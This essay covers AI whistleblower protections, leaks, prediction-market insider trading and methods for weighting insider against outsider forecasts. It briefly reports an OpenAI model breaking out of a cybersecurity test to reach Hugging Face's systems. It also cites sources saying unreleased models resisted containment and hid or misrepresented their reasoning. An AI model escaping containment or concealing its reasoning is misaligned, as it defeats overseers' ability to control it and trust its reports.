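An engineer who describes an unreleased model to an outsider is usually breaking a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws create exceptions by forbidding employers to punish staff for certain reports. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe their company is breaking the law and report it to a government agency or to someone at work with the authority to deal with it.

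SB 53 widened whistleblower protections at AI companies, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee can now report breaches of SB 53 itself, such as hiding a serious incident or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The protections cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague able to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief the board every quarter. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*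 (2025).

It is not yet clear how many employees California's AI safety law protects when they report a catastrophic danger. A court could decide that the group includes everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that contractors get no protection, although early drafts of the bill included them and they often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but the employee can also sue for damages. If the reported danger breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act.

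Some employees' protection may depend on how much compute their company used to train its models, which the company keeps secret. SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model above its compute threshold, and in late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and European rules govern.

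In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, show why the lack of a minimum matters, using the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

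The bill was still in its first Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and extended the protections to contractors. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the protections do not become law before the new Congress meets in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce them.

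In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for whistleblowers, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors and shareholders, can use it to send documents to the AI Office and answer its follow-up questions anonymously. Protection from retaliation began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned at the launch.

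| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee, for breaches of the law; only some safety-related staff, for catastrophic risk | Employees, plus contractors in the defense-bill version | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law; catastrophic risk | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
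| Who receives it | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | People inside the company and the authorities | European AI Office |
| Latest known status | In force since January 2026 | In committee in June 2026; also offered as a defense-bill amendment | Open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 |
| Does it cover a model that is merely ahead of schedule? | No | Only if the model is itself a danger | No |

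The last row matters most for forecasting. An engineer might see an internal model do something that outsiders don't expect before 2029, but building such a model is legal, and the model may endanger nobody. An OpenAI researcher who had told forecasters in 2023 that the RLSlow experiments were working would have had no protection then and would have none under these laws now. The federal bill comes closest to protecting such a disclosure, since a large secret lead in hacking could plausibly count as a danger to national security, though a large lead in mathematics probably couldn't.

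A company's lead becomes reportable if the company lies about it. An employee could go to the attorney general if a developer understated its internal models' abilities in a public statement about catastrophic risk. Securities law may cover more, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and misleading them about its models could be illegal whether or not anyone is in danger. AIWI, an AI whistleblower support group, advises American insiders that they may qualify for Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower protection but should see a lawyer first. The SEC keeps tips confidential, though, so forecasters would hear about one only if it led to a case.

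### What changed after 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

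The letter said that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks weren't yet illegal. It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to set up ways to raise concerns anonymously.

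OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after another dispute over whether its confidentiality agreements stopped staff from talking to regulators. In the summer of 2025, *Call on AI Companies*, which announced a campaign for openness, found that five of the six companies it was targeting still hadn't published theirs. One company, which the campaigners haven't named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. OpenAI has since updated its own, according to The Information. Both companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets.

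It is hard to tell how safe staff feel raising concerns. Transformer noted that OpenAI's 2024 channel for doing so ran through the legal team that would defend the company against a complaint. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that staff will see the firing as a warning whatever the reason for it, because almost nobody could prove retaliation.

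Now that the non-disparagement terms have ended, former employees can tell forecasters how worried they are and when they expect superhuman AI, but confidentiality agreements still cover what they saw. Their opinions can be valuable. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its largely accurate *AI 2027* about a year after leaving OpenAI. Anything he knew about particular models was out of date by then, so his judgment must have mattered more than his inside information.

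### The Axios report of November 24

Employees who want the public to know about an unreleased model still mostly talk to journalists on condition of anonymity. In the largest recent case, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to the sources, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and in internal tests the models were difficult or impossible to contain and some hid or misrepresented their reasoning. The sources also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company, and whether to train new ones at all.

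The article gives no benchmark score, time horizon or date for any of these models, so "far more powerful" could mean two months of progress or a year. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months and 10 in a year.

Outsiders could check the claim ten days later, which is unusual. Kaplan's December figures put Anthropic's lead at two or three months, and OpenAI's loss figures imply about the same. Anyone who took "far more powerful" to mean a one-year lead would have overestimated the lead at least fourfold. The sources weren't necessarily exaggerating, because three months is a lot of progress at the current pace, and they may have been thinking of hacking or AI research, where the lead can be longer.

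The weight of two dozen sources depends on how independent they are. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a lead longer than six months at 20 percent, and thinks an employee is twice as likely to say "far more powerful" if the lead really is that long. If 24 employees had each reached that view separately, their reports would multiply the odds by 2^24, or almost 17 million. But if they had all watched the same two demonstrations, or heard about them over lunch, their reports might count as only two independent ones, which would multiply the odds by four and raise the chance to 50 percent. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because anonymity hides the sources' jobs and whether they had used the models. Some of the people Mills spoke to about the debate over new training didn't work for either company.

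The number of sources is also poor evidence of how common their view is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1 percent thought the models too dangerous to release, a reporter could find 100 people who did. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to contact a reporter, and a reporter writing about those worries has more reason to interview them.

I think the article was most useful to forecasters for what it reported about releases. If staff are seriously discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models, the internal lead is more likely to grow, and questions that depend on public models will resolve later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios on the record that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". After reading the article,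 a forecaster should have moved expected release dates later by more than they moved expected capabilities earlier.

A vague leak can still be worth taking seriously. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery connected with Q*, a project whose model could solve some school-level mathematics. The Verge then quoted someone familiar with the matter who said the board had received no such letter, and school mathematics didn't sound like much of a breakthrough. But Q* led to o1, and outsiders who concluded from the leak that OpenAI was making progress on reasoning knew this ten months before o1 was released.

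### Cheap false leaks

Anyone can post a fake leak. In the summer of 2024, anonymous accounts on X attracted large audiences by promising OpenAI releases that didn't arrive. Each fake leak makes people less likely, sometimes much less likely, to believe a real one.

Suppose a real breakthrough leads to leaked reports half the time, and false reports of a breakthrough circulate in 5 percent of months without one. A report then multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by ten, so a forecaster who started at 10 percent should go to 53 percent. If hoaxers raise the false rate to 25 percent, the same report only doubles the odds, and the forecaster should go only to 18 percent. A genuine whistleblower who posted on X that "the intelligence explosion has started" would probably get about the same reception as the hoaxers.

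A company that wanted to hide a breakthrough would therefore benefit from a steady supply of fake leaks. People seeking attention already produce many of them. A company could in theory produce them too, but there is no good evidence that any has.

Leakers can protect themselves against this problem by giving details that are hard to invent and easy to check. A copy of an internal report with test scores would be better evidence than a vague description. So would a claim with a date, such as that the company will announce a proof of a particular conjecture next month. Journalists can also help, since Axios can confirm that a source works at OpenAI without revealing who it is, while readers of an anonymous post can't check where its author works.

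True leaks may also become rarer. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about any one result, and AI can watch staff computers for signs that someone is copying documents. If so, an absence of leaks will be weaker evidence that nothing has happened.

### Bets on confidential information

Placing a misleading bet costs more than writing a misleading post. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30 percent chance. An employee who knows that the company will launch a product on Thursday can buy contracts on the launch at 30 cents and more than triple the money. The purchase pushes up the price, which outsiders can see. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the platforms have encouraged people with inside information to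 trade because it provides a "signal".

At least one case involves a frontier developer's own secrets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, says that OpenAI dismissed someone who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company hasn't named the employee or revealed what they bet on. Its policy explicitly bans staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

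Other suspicious trades are public because Polymarket records them on a blockchain. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. In one case, summarized by Ground News, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. A large, well-timed bet from a new account suggests insider trading, but the bettor could also be an outsider who noticed a clue or someone copying the other accounts.

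Prosecutors have started to treat such bets as crimes. In May 2026 they charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Fortune, 2026). The bets concerned search trends rather than AI models. Google put him on leave. It said he had found the information with a tool available to all its employees (Axios, *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). The US commodities regulator brought a separate civil case. In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, arguing in effect that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). By August Polymarket itself had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

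It is harder to establish whether these trades made prices more accurate. Evidence from the stock market suggests that insider trading can have this effect. The economist Lisa Meulbroek studied illegal trades that the SEC had prosecuted, and found in 1992 that share prices moved about 3 percent on the days when insiders traded. Almost half of the rise in a company's share price before a takeover announcement happened on those days. Prediction markets seem to work similarly for military events. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) treats the bets as a leak of classified plans, which suggests that the prices carried information.

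For AI, though, the information seems to arrive too late to be of much use. Someone who saw the browser bets as soon as the buying began learned of the launch 40 hours early, about 2 percent of a 2.5-month internal lead. Insiders have good reasons to wait, because a launch planned three months ahead may slip, and a bet made two days before the launch ties up money for only two days. Most contracts are also about when a company will release something or whose model will top a ranking, so an employee who knows how much AI speeds up the company's research has almost nothing to bet on.

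Insiders can make markets worse as well. Every dollar an insider wins comes from another trader, and people who expect to lose to insiders will stop trading or demand better prices. With fewer traders, the market becomes less reliable on questions that no insider can answer, such as what AI will be able to do in 2030. A rich trader could also pose as an insider by buying through a dozen new accounts, wait for others to follow and sell to them at the higher price.

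Companies could collect the same kind of information legally by running markets for their own staff. In 2015 the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25 percent less squared error than those of the companies' own experts. Google's market was too optimistic about Google, but its experienced traders tended to bet against that bias. A frontier developer could ask its staff to trade on what its models will be able to do in a year, and publish the prices after a three-month delay to protect its secrets. Outsiders would then have a record of insiders' forecasts to score.

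## How to combine insider and outsider forecasts

Even with a published record of insiders' forecasts, outsiders would have to decide how much weight to give them. Insiders can be both better informed and more biased than outsiders. Statisticians have ways to measure information and bias on the same scale and use them to calculate the weights.

### Bias, missing information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as always predicting AI advances too early. Missing information is relevant evidence that the forecaster hasn't seen or used. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster's answer depends on their mood.

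They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and players give the probability of two heads. A player's score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else.

| Player | Probability given to two heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
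| Sees neither toss and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.250 |

An insider is like the player who sees the first toss. If that player thought the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time, their error would rise only from 0.125 to 0.130. Enough bias can cancel out an information advantage, but in this game the player would have to think the coin landed heads more than about 85 percent of the time to do worse than an unbiased player who saw nothing.

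For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event into one number, Z\*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z\* is positive. A forecaster's own reading of the evidence is Z. Then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything.

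They applied this to the American intelligence tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Thirty days before an outcome, removing all noise would have cut ordinary forecasters' error by about half, and removing bias by about a quarter. Complete information would have removed the rest. About half of the superforecasters' advantage over ordinary trained teams came from less noise, and only about a fifth from more information.

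A group of ordinary outsiders can get much of the same benefit by averaging their forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But neither a superforecaster nor an average can supply a fact that no outsider knows. The tournament was about world politics, and missing information may matter more in AI, where a few companies hold so much of the relevant information.

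### Weighting two forecasts

Suppose an insider and an outsider each predict the date of some milestone, and their errors are independent. Let s be the typical size of a forecaster's error from missing information and noise, and let t be the uncertainty about their bias, both in months. Independent errors add up as squares, so the total variance is s² + t². The combination with the smallest expected squared error weights each forecast in proportion to

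1 ÷ (s² + t²).

The following numbers are illustrative. The insider has seen more, so s is 6, but may be more biased, so t is 12. For the outsider, s is 12 and t is 6. Both forecasts have a total variance of 180, so they get equal weight. If the insider expects the milestone in 12 months and the outsider expects it in 36, the combined forecast is 24 months.

Suppose the company discloses enough to cut the outsider's s to 8. The outsider's variance falls to 64 + 36 = 100, and their weight rises to about 64 percent. If both forecast dates stayed the same, the combined forecast would move to about 27 months. A disclosure that useful would probably change the outsider's date too.

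The result depends heavily on the insider's t, and much of the argument about deferring to insiders is a disagreement about its size. Nobody has measured t for staff at frontier developers. With the outsider's original numbers, raising the insider's t from 12 to 24 months would cut the insider's weight from 50 to 23 percent.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they combine studies of unequal quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalyzed eight studies of a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. They asked assessors to judge how large each study's biases might be and in which direction. Allowing for those biases changed the combined estimate by only about 10 percent but almost tripled its variance. Someone who combines AI forecasts without allowing for uncertain bias may likewise get a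 reasonable date but far too narrow a range.

### Correcting a known bias

If a forecaster's bias is known, it is best to subtract it. Suppose a company's staff have a long record of predicting dates 12 months too early. Giving their forecast half the weight would still leave the combined forecast six months too early, even if the outsiders were unbiased. Adding 12 months to the staff's dates would remove the error. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger advised forecasters in 1969 to check for bias and correct it before combining forecasts.

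Some uncertainty remains after the correction, because nobody knows a bias exactly. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes subtracting the best estimate of a bias and then giving the result less weight to account for the remaining uncertainty. An insider who is consistently a year too optimistic is therefore more useful than one whose bias is unknown. In the example, if a good track record cut the insider's t from 12 months to 6, their weight would rise from 50 to 71 percent.

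Outsiders' forecasts need correcting too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated AI progress. But panels have come to expect faster progress since 2022, so correcting current forecasts for those underestimates might overshoot.

### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

A hundred outsiders who agree are not a hundred independent witnesses, because they use the same public results and miss the same unreleased models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If J forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, the group is worth

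n = J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. However many people join, n can never exceed 1/ρ.

Correlations between forecasters can be high. *Why Are Experts Correlated*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the 13 were worth only about 1.6 independent forecasters. The correlation between errors was probably lower, though, because accurate forecasts are similar to one another simply by being close to the actual outcome.

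In the milestone example, suppose that 80 of the outsider's variance of 180 is personal noise and the other 100 comes from error that all outsiders share. The correlation between any two outsiders' errors is then 0.56, and the average of a hundred outsiders is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones. When combined with the forecast of a single insider whose variance is 180, the outsiders' average should get 64 percent of the weight. Treating the outsiders as independent would give it 99 percent.

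The same applies to colleagues at one company. If only 18 of the insider's variance of 180 is personal noise, a hundred colleagues provide about as much information as 1.1 independent insiders. A minister who has already heard from one engineer at Anthropic would learn more from an engineer at OpenAI than from ten more at Anthropic.

Insiders and outsiders also share some errors with each other, since both rely on public trends. If c is the covariance between their errors and V is each forecaster's total variance, then

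outsider's weight = (V of insider − c) ÷ (V of insider + V of outsider − 2c).

With variances of 180 for the insider and 100 for the outsider, the outsider's weight is 64 percent when c is 0 and 72 percent when c is 50. Shared error therefore shifts weight toward the more accurate forecaster. However, estimating c requires many past forecasts by both people, and *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help* (2026) warns that c is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

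Forecasters who try to calculate ideal weights for combining forecasts often do worse than those who take a simple average. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, calls this the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, to be changed only for a specific reason, such as knowing that one forecaster has used an unreleased model.

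Any average of forecasts also loses some private information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors, one who has seen only a patient's scan and one who has seen only a blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90 percent. Any average of their answers is 90 percent, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident. If 80 percent of such patients are healthy and the two tests err independently, the probability given both results is about 95 percent.

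Suppose an engineer and a superforecaster both give a milestone a 40 percent chance. The engineer then sees a good internal result, the superforecaster notices unusually large chip orders, and each raises their forecast to 60 percent. If the two clues are independent, the combined forecast should be about 77 percent. So it helps to ask forecasters what changed their minds as well as what their final forecasts are.

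### Deferring to someone whose evidence is secret

An engineer at a frontier developer often can't say what changed their mind. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to adopt the opinion of someone whose evidence you can't see. Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging what information implies. The engineer is more likely to be the first kind of expert, and a superforecaster the second.

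Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers an advisor whose judgment you trust completely but who lacks some evidence that you have. He calls such an advisor a guru. You should believe what you expect the guru would believe after learning your extra evidence. If P is your probability for a claim H, P′ is the guru's, and X is your extra evidence, then

P(H, given that the guru's probabilities are P′) = P′(H, given X).

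For example, a minister may know that earlier forecasts from the engineer's company took twice as long as expected to come true. The minister should then ask what probability the engineer would give given that record, and defer to that answer instead of the original 60 percent.

The argument for deferring is that a secret fact is just as relevant as a public one. Suppose the engineer knows everything the superforecaster knows, has also used an unreleased model, and reasons equally well and without bias. If the superforecaster could see the model, they would agree with the engineer. If they keep their old estimate, they are choosing a guess they know is less informed. The formula for shared errors gives the same result. The superforecaster's errors include all of the engineer's, so c equals the engineer's variance and the superforecaster's weight is zero.

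The argument against deferring to the engineer is that the engineer's reasoning may be what is in doubt, since insiders and outsiders have made forecasts decades apart from evidence that both could see. A superforecaster who defers accepts the engineer's interpretation as well as the engineer's evidence. Because that evidence is secret, nobody outside the company can check whether the conclusion follows from it.

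This objection hardly applies to what the engineer has seen a model do, so an outsider who trusts the engineer's honesty can defer almost completely to those observations. When the engineer predicts the next few years, the outsider should treat the engineer more like what Elga calls an epistemic peer, whose conclusions deserve the same weight as one's own.

### Weights for different questions

These are rough starting weights for combining one insider's forecast with one well-informed outsider's, after correcting both for any known bias. They are judgments based on the evidence about each kind of question, not measurements.

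| Question | Insider's weight | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| What will public models be able to do next year? | 65% | Lower if the insider hasn't used an unreleased model |
| How fast is a rival company progressing? | 45% | Higher if the insider recently worked there |
| How fast is AI-driven research going? | 60% | Lower if the outsider has seen internal data |
| How will AI affect the economy? | 30% | Higher for the company's own sales |
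| When will something decades away happen? | 50% | Lower if the insider's forecast repeats a company view |

An insider's advantage in forecasting next year's capabilities comes mostly from the first few months, whose models they may already have used. Satopää and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in the intelligence tournament, where teamwork added more information close to an outcome and reduced bias more at longer range, although the longest range they studied was 60 days. An outsider can narrow the gap by first adjusting the public trend for how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

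Employees know little more than outsiders about a rival's progress, though some companies track rumors about their competitors well. Buck Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. An outsider with friends at several companies may know more about the whole field than an employee of any one of them.

A minister who wants to know when the first company will reach a milestone could ask an insider at each company about that company alone. Simply taking the earliest answer would be a mistake, because the earliest of several forecasts is often the one with the most optimistic error. If three companies would all reach the milestone on the same day, and each insider's typical error was six months, the earliest forecast would be about five months too early on average.

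For the pace of AI-driven research, insiders have the best data but have found it hard to interpret, as Anthropic's fourfold survey result showed. Evaluators such as METR deserve more weight than either insiders or outsiders, since they have seen much of the internal data and own no shares in the company. The engineer gives a 60 percent chance that AI will run most AI research by the end of 2027, and the superforecaster gives 20 percent. Weighting the engineer's forecast at 60 percent and the superforecaster's at 40 percent produces a combined forecast of 44 percent. If the engineer would drop to 45 percent after learning how early insiders' past forecasts have been, the combined forecast would be 35 percent.

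Economists deserve more weight on economic effects because they know more about how firms and workers respond to new technology. But they may misjudge what the technology will be able to do, so it is better to split the question and have each group answer the part it knows about. Suppose a forecast that leans towards insiders gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. An economist puts the chance of high unemployment at 20 percent if that happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 percent.

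For forecasts of events decades away, secret information hardly matters. If a forecaster's typical error is ten years, removing an independent error of 2.5 months would reduce it from 120 months to 119.97. Low noise also gives little advantage, because averaging removes most noise. The main uncertainty is about bias, and no one has a track record long enough to measure it. The average insider forecast and the average outsider forecast should therefore get equal weight, however many people are in each group, and the combined forecast should have a range wide enough to include both.
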